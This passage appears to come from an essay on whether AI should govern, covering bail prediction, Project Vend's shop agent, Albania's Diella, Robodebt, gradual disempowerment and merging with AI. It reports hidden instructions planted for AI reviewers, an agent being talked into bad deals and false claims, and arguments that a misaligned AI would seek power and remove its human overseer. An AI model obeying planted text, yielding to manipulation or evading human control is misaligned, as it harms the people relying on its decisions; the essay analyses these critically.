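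Consistency explains part of the advantage. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that copied how individual psychologists weighed the results of a personality test when diagnosing patients. The formulas tended to be slightly more accurate than the psychologists themselves, because they applied the same weights to every patient.

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error like this:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

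Bias is how far judgements are off on average, and noise is how much they scatter around that average. Suppose officials' estimates of the cost of a road repair are €3,000 too high on average and scatter by €6,000. In thousands of euros, their average squared error is 3² + 6² = 45. A machine whose estimates are always exactly €5,000 too high has an average squared error of 5² = 25, so by this measure it judges a single repair better. But over 1,000 repairs the officials' scatter mostly cancels out, and they overestimate the total by about €3 million, while the machine overestimates it by €5 million. If one system makes every decision in a country, its bias matters more than the bias of one official among hundreds.

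Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, described a case where a person should overrule the formula. The formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but if he has just broken his leg, he will probably stay at home. People tend to see too many such exceptions, which is one reason formulas predict more accurately than they do. But governments do face real exceptions, such as a new disease or a war, with no past cases on which to base a formula.

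### Can a machine know enough?

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail decisions in New York City, where judges have to weigh the risk that a defendant won't return to court. The model learned from far more cases than a judge sees in a career. The researchers estimated that following it could have cut failures to appear by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing failures to appear.

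This was a calculation from past cases, and results in practice have been less impressive. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, and that the rise faded as judges went back to their old habits. Supporters of machine government could fairly blame the judges. In the experiments on human-AI teams described earlier, people also often made the result worse when the AI was better on its own.

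Predicting whether someone will come to court is a narrow task with a clear answer, unlike running an economy. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could know enough to run one. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it use it without reporting it to anyone. Prices let them coordinate anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

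In 1967 Oskar Lange, an economist who favoured socialism, replied that a computer could now solve the equations that a market solves by trial and error. But Hayek's objection was about getting the knowledge to calculate with, so even today's much faster computers don't answer it. AI makes a better reply possible, because it can ask people what they know. The AI interviewer in Park's study of digital twins talked to more than 1,000 people for two hours each, and it could presumably have talked to a million.

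Interviews would recover a good deal of what people can put into words, but would work less well where people have a reason to lie. A company bidding for a contract knows what the job will cost, and it has as much reason to hide this from a machine as from a ministry. Hayek's argument applies to every central planner, so it supports leaving decisions to markets and local people but gives no reason to prefer a human planner to a machine.

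### Can machines coordinate people?

Machines already manage human affairs better than people do where people agree on the goal, as in matching kidney donors with patients. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney would not suit them. Software searches for swaps among many such pairs, so that each donor gives to a stranger and each patient receives a suitable kidney. There are far too many possible combinations to search by hand. But doctors and officials decide what counts as a good set of swaps, including how much priority to give children.

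Coordinating people is harder when they disagree about the goal. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help with this. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it in 2024 with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to choose a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine used their criticisms to revise it.

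Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also included minority criticisms, not just the majority's view. An edge of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators weren't professionals. But unlike a human mediator, the machine could serve thousands of groups at once.

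The Habermas Machine wrote statements but made no decisions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that it couldn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. A statement that everyone can accept may also avoid the hard part of a decision, such as who pays. In 2025 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, trained language models to represent individual people in such discussions, which raises the same problems as software agents that vote. The same year, Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud welcomed AI as a way to discover what people might agree on, but warned against using it to make binding decisions.

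### Machines in charge of a shop

Running a small business is a fairer test of management than making a single prediction, because the manager has to set prices, order stock and deal with customers who want a bargain. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

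The agent was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Hayek worried that local knowledge would never reach the planner, but in this case the agent received it and didn't act on it.

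The agent was also inconsistent. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Grove's evidence is about fixed formulas, so it doesn't apply to an agent that customers can persuade.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that results improved in the second phase. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and the shop rarely ended a week at a loss. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, which Anthropic says reminded it why bureaucracy matters.

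Adding a manager was less successful. A second agent, the "CEO", set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got their money back. The CEO also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other. Neither objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the CEO. The shopkeeper eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

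Anthropic suspects that many of these errors arose because it trained the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The models are now more than a year old and their successors are much more capable, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what AI can do today. The models' susceptibility to pressure is more worrying for government, because the people pressuring them would be richer and more determined than Anthropic's staff.

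Andon Labs has since signed a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, since the shop needed people to stock its shelves. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent also handles inventory, pricing and suppliers. Its main early mistake was ordering too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). These reports date from the month the shop opened, too soon to know whether it could make a profit. Even if it does, governing differs from running a shop. A shop can copy thousands of others and goes bankrupt if it fails, while a government has fewer examples to copy and its mistakes can continue for years.

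### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member overseeing all public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he called it immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He also said that it never sleeps and has no personal interests, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

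Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. According to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and an IT expert saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions independently. That month it won an award for government innovation in Dubai. The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, saying she had licensed her face and voice for the chatbot, not for a minister.

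A year after the announcement, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) adds that Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new system for centralised procurement. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a file on each business so bidders no longer have to gather their own papers. A second AI, Gjoni, will work on particular procurement processes. Anyone with doubts will be able to check the process manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is useful clerical work, close to what Licklider wanted computers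 to do in 1960, but much less than Rama first promised.

The people who control Diella have interests, even if Diella has none. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. Nicole Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, notes that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and suspect that officials took kickbacks. As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No evidence has emerged that anyone used Diella to commit fraud.

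The allegations still expose a gap in Rama's argument. Even if nobody can bribe a program, someone can bribe the official who writes its instructions, chooses its data or decides which tenders it sees. Software that scored the bids perfectly would also miss corruption that happens before any bid arrives, such as an official writing the requirements so that only one company can meet them, or after the award, such as the winner negotiating a higher price.

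Albania's Constitutional Court also rejected the idea that Diella holds office when it dismissed a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament in October 2026. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court considers Diella a platform for processing data, with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The official or body that the law puts in charge remains responsible for anything done with it. Since Diella appears to have awarded no contracts, Albania's experience can't yet show whether a machine would award them better.

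### Targets and inherited bias

Even an honest owner has to tell a machine what to aim for, and what governments want is often hard to measure. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software underestimated how ill the black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those it selected automatically from 18 to 47 per cent. The software predicted costs accurately, and predicting them more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

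Supporters of machine judgement can fairly reply that officials also chase bad targets and have biases, and that nobody can rerun an official's decisions with one fact changed. Obermeyer's team examined the software's scores for thousands of patients, found the cause of the bias and, working with the manufacturer, showed that a target combining costs with health cut it by 84 per cent. Retraining a whole profession would take much longer. However, outsiders can examine software this way only if its owner lets them see the data, and a government that wanted to favour its friends would have reason to refuse.

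The people a machine judges will also adapt to its target, as Dubarle feared. If a system picks only the lowest bid, companies can bid low and ask for more money later. They may also try to influence the software directly. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. A company could hide similar text in a bid. Officials can fall for tricks too, but they may not all fall for the same one. If a single system judges every tender in the country, a trick that fools it will keep working until someone notices.

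A government could test much of this before giving a machine any power. For a year, it could have the system score tenders while officials kept making the decisions, pay outsiders to try to cheat the system, and then compare its choices with the officials'. The comparison would be incomplete, because nobody would find out how the losing bidders would have done the work. Kleinberg's team had the same problem with jailed defendants, since nobody could know whether they would have come back to court. To fill the gap, the government could let the machine decide a random share of small road contracts and check a few years later which roads had lasted.

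## Should people accept rule by a machine that decides better?

Suppose the trial with the road contracts went well, and the machine later did just as well with taxes, hospitals and schools. Some people would have no objection left. Others think a government can make excellent decisions without having the right to make them.

### The people behind the machine

Norbert Wiener objected to Dubarle's governing machine because he feared that one person or a small group would use such machines to control everyone else. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he considered the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He also feared leaders who had no machine but whose methods were as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already governing partly in this way, by applying the mathematics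 of games to war and propaganda.

Wiener thought the machine itself was too crude to fear, which is less convincing now that AI is no longer crude. His fear of its owners still applies, because a better machine gives them more power. For example, the more accurately a dictator's software predicts protests, the worse off the public is. Judging whether a machine decides well therefore requires knowing whose aims it serves.

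Wiener thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", or knowledge of what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about the mechanism but not the music. He warned that a machine that cannot learn will carry out a badly chosen wish exactly as stated, and that one that can learn may make decisions its owners would never have accepted. The owners remain responsible for the results in both cases.

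### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Supporters of machine government could answer Wiener by giving the machine honest owners and aims that most people share. They would still have to deal with an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by the wise. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the case for such rule in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, and how legitimate a way of deciding is depends on whether it reaches them. A legitimate government is one with the right to make rules and enforce them.
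2. Some people are better than others at recognising these outcomes.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.
4. So power should go to the people who know best.

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority over the rest. A dietitian may know what a stranger ought to eat, yet she has no right to decide what he eats. Estlund thinks anyone who wants to force people to obey owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The same reasoning applies to a machine that knows best.

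Danaher built his own argument on Estlund's. He uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. No computer has to seize power for this to happen, and officials may still sign every document. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
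3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of its decisions.

Danaher defends the first premise by arguing that neither results nor procedures are enough by themselves. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Judging by procedures alone would put a respectful process beyond criticism even when it predictably ended in disaster. He thinks citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to find likely tax evaders. Just telling them what the program does isn't enough, though he doesn't expect them to read its code.

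Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room, so very different products share a shelf. The arrangement is efficient, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He expects public decisions to become similarly hard to understand, because companies and government agencies keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers can't explain, and each new program runs on top of many others that nobody understands as a whole.

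The second premise is less secure than it was in 2016. A language model can explain a decision in plain words and answer as many questions about it as people ask, which few tax offices do. But its explanation may not describe what produced the decision. Officials also make up reasons afterwards, but a court can question them under oath and search their emails for different ones.

The first premise may also be too strong, since hardly anyone understands the safety standards for bridges, and few people think this makes the standards illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights. For example, someone who can't find out why she lost her benefits can't show that the decision broke the law. This version is easier to defend, and it requires governments to protect particular rights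 rather than make everything understandable.

Danaher looked at several remedies and found problems with each:

- **Human review.** European law has restricted fully automated decisions about individuals since 1995. But reviewers may not understand the program, and if only experts do, citizens have to trust the experts, which brings back rule by those who know best.
- **Better brains.** Drugs or implants might make people somewhat cleverer, but not clever enough to follow a calculation with billions of parts.
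- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials as officials record them. This would give them more data without helping them understand how a program had used it.
- **A personal AI.** Everyone could have software to explain the government's software, but they would depend on whoever built it. Danaher also noted that strong chess players sometimes did worse with a computer because they second-guessed it too often, so the partnership might teach people to defer.

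Chatbots have made the personal AI far more practical than it was when Danaher wrote, but its users still depend on its maker. He thought the best hope was to combine a legal right to review with some form of enhancement, possibly including merging with machines.

### Is a kind master still a master?

Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, object to machine rule even if everyone understands it. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but he could, and the slave has to hope he stays kind. On this view, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. Even if a machine always treated citizens well, they would be unfree if they could not correct or replace it.

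A machine may not be capable of being a master, though. A storm can destroy a house without dominating its owner, because it has no will. If a machine also has no will, only the people who can reprogram it are masters, and a machine that nobody could alter would dominate no one. That conclusion seems wrong for something like Goertzel's AI Nanny. Republicans could reply that its builders had imposed their will on everyone who came after them.

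Existing governments also have great power over people who never agreed to it, and one voter among millions can't stop them. But republicans accept such power if citizens share control of the government and can challenge what it does. They would have to accept a machine on the same terms, though their argument still rules out one that people can't overrule or remove.

### When deferring is reasonable

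People often defer to experts without feeling ruled by them. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and the British government lets the Bank of England set interest rates. Danaher admits that public life already depends on deference like this, but he regards it as a compromise that people should overcome if they can.

He is probably too hard on it. The patient chose to have the operation, and can sue if the surgeon was careless. The Bank pursues an inflation target that the government sets, and Parliament could take its powers back. In both cases experts choose the means, somebody else sets the goals, and the arrangement can be ended. The software that matches kidney donors with patients fits the same pattern.

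A legislature could set the goals and budget of a machine government and give it a mandate that expired unless the legislature renewed it. For individual cases, Danaher cites a proposal by the researchers Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, under which people would learn that an automated system had singled them out, see the evidence and the reasoning, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge.

Less accurate decision-makers can also do less lasting harm if they allow appeals. In a hypothetical example, a machine decides a million benefit claims, gets 2 per cent of them wrong and allows no appeals, so 20,000 people are left with a wrong decision. Officials get 3 per cent wrong, but half of the 30,000 people affected win an appeal, which leaves 15,000. With equally effective appeals, the machine would leave only 10,000.

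Such a design has two weak points. Goals and means are hard to separate, since a machine told to shorten hospital waiting lists still has to make the political choice of whose operation to delay. The appeal judges may also be worse at the task than the machine, so overruling it freely would add mistakes, as many people did in the experiments on human-AI teams. Yet they would serve no purpose if they never overruled it. They would be most useful where the machine lacked a fact, such as the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example, or had applied an unlawful rule.

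### Robodebt

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a computer program that applied an unlawful rule to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

This works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. A man might have no job for half the year and correctly claim benefits, then earn A$26,000 in the other half. The program counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. It treats the money counted in those fortnights as income he hid, and sends him a demand for repayment. He then has to prove that he doesn't owe the money, perhaps with payslips from several years ago.

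TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the sum at A$1.76 billion and reports that the government pursued it with little or no human oversight. A public inquiry called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three suicides. In 2020 the government settled a lawsuit covering about 400,000 people. It agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop demands for another A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the victims went back to court and won a further A$475 million.

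A judge approved that settlement in June 2026, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above what the program had claimed. About 125,000 people will receive compensation, and the government planned a law to exempt it from tax, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports.

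People could appeal, but this achieved little. From 2017 some members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt by itself. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and the department neither challenged them in court nor changed the program. Each ruling helped only the person who had won it, and others kept receiving demands. The government gave up the method only when it faced a case in the Federal Court in 2019. An appeal system for automated decisions therefore has to be able to change the rule as well as the individual result.

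Robodebt is weak evidence about AI, because the program did a simple division and officials chose to rely on it. When Australia's anti-corruption commission reinvestigated the affair, 28 of its 39 witnesses were public servants, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. The program treated irregular incomes as regular ones, which a machine as good as the one imagined here would not do. The method was also simple enough to understand, so Danaher's worry about opacity doesn't explain the failure. Wiener comes closer to explaining it when he writes that an organisation that uses people as cogs is itself a machine, whether or not it owns a computer. Better software would not have helped if the same officials had made it apply the same rule.

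### What happens when a state no longer needs its people?

Elections and appeals protect people only while those in power have reasons to respect the outcomes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove many of those reasons even if no machine rebels and no leader plans a coup.

In their account, people keep institutions on their side deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because institutions need them. States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public schooling and political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to shoot at their neighbours. Companies need staff and customers, who are mostly the same people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays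 for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

AI could weaken this need one sensible decision at a time:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper or better. Competitors have to follow or lose business, and governments and armies face similar pressure from rival countries.
2. Income shifts from wages to the owners of AI, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of workers.
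3. The state now loses little if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy, and it can use machines to watch and police them.
4. Politicians have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to AI companies, which use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This makes the next replacement easier.

Making individual AI systems obedient would not prevent this outcome, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator asked. Taxing AI and paying everyone an income would help with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens depend on a state that no longer needed them. In their milder scenario, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

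The closest real comparison is with states that live off oil, and the evidence from them is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state gets its money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people.

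History also shows that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slave owners depended on the labour of people they gave no rights. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the owners had to keep their slaves alive and fear a revolt, while a state with machine workers and machine soldiers would need to do neither. Pensioners are a better counterexample, because governments spend heavily on them long after they stop working. Pensioners can vote, and politicians who ignore them lose elections. Nobody knows whether votes would be as effective if the whole electorate had stopped working.

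*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may fail because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and paying customers, which a society in turmoil might stop providing. This is a good objection to the harsher scenario but a weaker one to the milder scenario, in which the economy grows and most people are comfortable, so there may be no turmoil.

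No state is close to doing without its people, and even in Albania, which has an AI "minister", officials still make the decisions. The argument describes a danger but doesn't show how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the danger, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how hard laws are for people to understand. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, although today's digital twins would be unreliable in that role. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

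### What the US and China have said about human control

Limits that put a country at a disadvantage are easier to accept if its rivals adopt them too. The United States and China have made a start. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports. In September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

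Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

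A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, describing an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention such an agreement. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. They also haven't settled which operations count as major.

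They would also have to decide what the human does. Danaher borrows from the debate about drones, which distinguishes weapons that fire only on a human command from weapons that fire by themselves unless a human stops them. Bessent's description could cover both. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but can hardly examine it.

Even a strict version would apply only to war, but most people deal with the state through its tax offices, benefit agencies and police. Xi's wording is broader, but it leaves open which humans should have control. If a dozen officials directed every police drone in a country, its AI would be under human control, but its people would still live under the kind of rule that Wiener feared.

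## Would merging with AI keep people in control of it?

Some technology founders would rather control AI by merging people with it than through treaties and laws. They would join people and AI so closely that the two no longer have separate interests. They present merging as a safety measure, which is a different claim from saying that it would make people cleverer.

### Altman's one team

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the argument in 2017, two years after he co-founded OpenAI. Altman, in *The Merge*, reasoned roughly as follows:

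1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is more intelligent than they are, and probably nothing can stop this.
2. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict.
3. People and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species.
4. The best outcome is therefore a merge, which puts everyone on "one team" whose members care about each other.

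A year earlier, Altman had been blunter, telling The New Yorker that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" (quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*).

The third step needs a defence because software has no evolved urge to dominate anyone. AI researchers argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable AI might seek power whatever its ultimate goal is.

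The last step of the argument is weaker. People fight wars against their own species and get on well with dogs. A team needs compatible aims, and Altman didn't explain how connecting a brain to a computer would produce them.

He also claimed the merge had already begun. Phones tell people what to do and when, he wrote, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He admitted he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. These are strange examples for someone who recommends merging, because in each one the machine directs the person.

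Altman said a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". But friends remain separate and can want different things, so people and AI would still be the two species he described. If a chatbot did care about its users, that would be because its makers had trained it well, so the friendship would result from safety work and couldn't replace it.

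Altman still favours merging, and co-founded Merge Labs to work towards it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier prediction that people would design their own descendants.

### Buterin's person at every step

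In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, arrived at merging by ruling out the alternatives. One was to put a single world body in charge of superintelligence. In all nine of the small Twitter polls he ran, most people preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly for any one group. Another was to let many AIs keep each other in check. He expected this arrangement to collapse because the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead, and he thought that even if the balance held, people would be little more than the AIs' pets.

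His own proposal starts with ordinary software. Most image generators at the time produced a finished image from one instruction, but he wanted tools that let an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. He also pointed to a design called the Open Agency Architecture, which splits an AI into separate parts for planning, acting and interpreting information, with human feedback between them.

Buterin didn't think people working with their hands could compete for long with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He would therefore add brain-computer interfaces, which might cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps mind uploading later. He argued that if people take part in every step of a decision, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something that nobody wanted.

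This is a better argument than Altman's because it gives the person a job to do. The problem is the millisecond speed of the exchange. In the pedal experiment described earlier, people needed about 200 milliseconds' warning just to cancel a movement of their own. An exchange much faster than that could pick up a person's reactions, but it would leave them no time to decide.

Since 2023 Buterin has mostly applied the idea to ordinary software. In August 2025 he criticised AI agents that work unsupervised and asked for models whose output people can edit. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that he would also like a brain interface that senses a person's emotional response while the AI is still generating. In February 2026 he objected to an agent designed to earn money and copy itself without human help. According to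 ForkLog, he warned that as AI grows more powerful, such projects raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome".

### Which will arrive first?

Merging with AI can't protect people from superhuman AI if it arrives before the merger. Even Kurzweil's timetable, which Fortune (2026) summarises, puts human-level AI about sixteen years before the merger, so people would spend years alongside machines they had not fully joined.

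Recent progress in both technologies makes the gap look worse. Neuralink's record for cursor control rose about two and a half times in the 31 months to October 2026. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which would mean more than twentyfold growth in 31 months. The two measures are too different for the ratio between them to mean much, but cursor control is already close to the limit that Zheng and Meister found for deliberate human action, and nobody has found such a limit for AI.

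Healthy people can't yet get a brain implant. Neuralink hopes to offer them one by 2030, and a product from Merge Labs may be years or decades away, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head, according to the same report.

In 2017, Altman wanted people to merge with machines so that they could survive superhuman AI. By June 2025, when he published *The Gentle Singularity*, he thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, and he treated good brain interfaces as something the superintelligence might invent. TechRadar quotes him imagining a breakthrough in materials science one year and "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next year". TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* places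 these advances in the period up to 2035. If people need a superintelligence to build the interfaces, they will have to control it for a while without them.

Supporters can reply that the link does not have to involve surgery. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain activity recorded from outside the skull into text. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines colleagues steering AI agents with a headband in 2027, AI models that read encoded thoughts directly by 2030, and devices that also write to the brain by 2035. She calls this optimistic but highly plausible.

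Her evidence is that Conduit's predictions get closer in meaning to what people actually wrote as the hours of training data increase, with each tenfold increase bringing the same improvement. That is encouraging for a company that can record volunteers without operating on them, though later improvements require vastly more data than early ones. Closeness in meaning is also a loose standard for giving orders, because software that compares meanings can rate "send the email" and "don't send the email" as very similar.

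Bashkansky compares the state of the field to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that wrote fluent sentences but often drifted off topic. If decoding improves as quickly as language models did, her dates are possible. But they are dates for when people could use decoding to tell an AI what to do, which they can already do by typing.

The other way to close the gap is to speed up brain interfaces or slow down AI. The engineer Trent McConaghy wants to accelerate brain interfaces as an answer to the risks of AI, an idea he calls "bci/acc" in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Bashkansky mentions that society might choose to limit the pace of AI. A long enough slowdown would give implants time to mature, but most of the protection would then come from the slowdown, and researchers could use the same years to work on AI safety directly.

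### A link doesn't change what the AI wants

Researchers call an AI "aligned" if its aims match what people want. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav collected the arguments for and against using brain implants to align AI, but couldn't find a clear account of how merging would do it. People don't need to merge with an AI to be safe if it is already aligned, and if it isn't, the link gives it a route into someone's brain. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had looked into the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made much the same point in a comment on a related post, writing that the plan "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with".

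Musk answers that the AI would feel like part of the person. In a 2017 article about Neuralink, the blogger Tim Urban reported Musk's comparison of the AI to the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion and drives. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI solved a problem would likewise say "I got it".

As niplav objects, the limbic system is not a more intelligent planner with goals of its own. Feeling in control would also be poor evidence of being in control. In the experiments on assisted cursors, people felt in control of movements that the computer had corrected, so a merged person might mistake an AI's plan for their own.

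A badly aligned AI would also have a reason to remove its human half from decisions, and niplav argues that it would try. A person who can interrupt the AI's plans can stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal is. The person would have to prevent their removal despite being slower than the AI.

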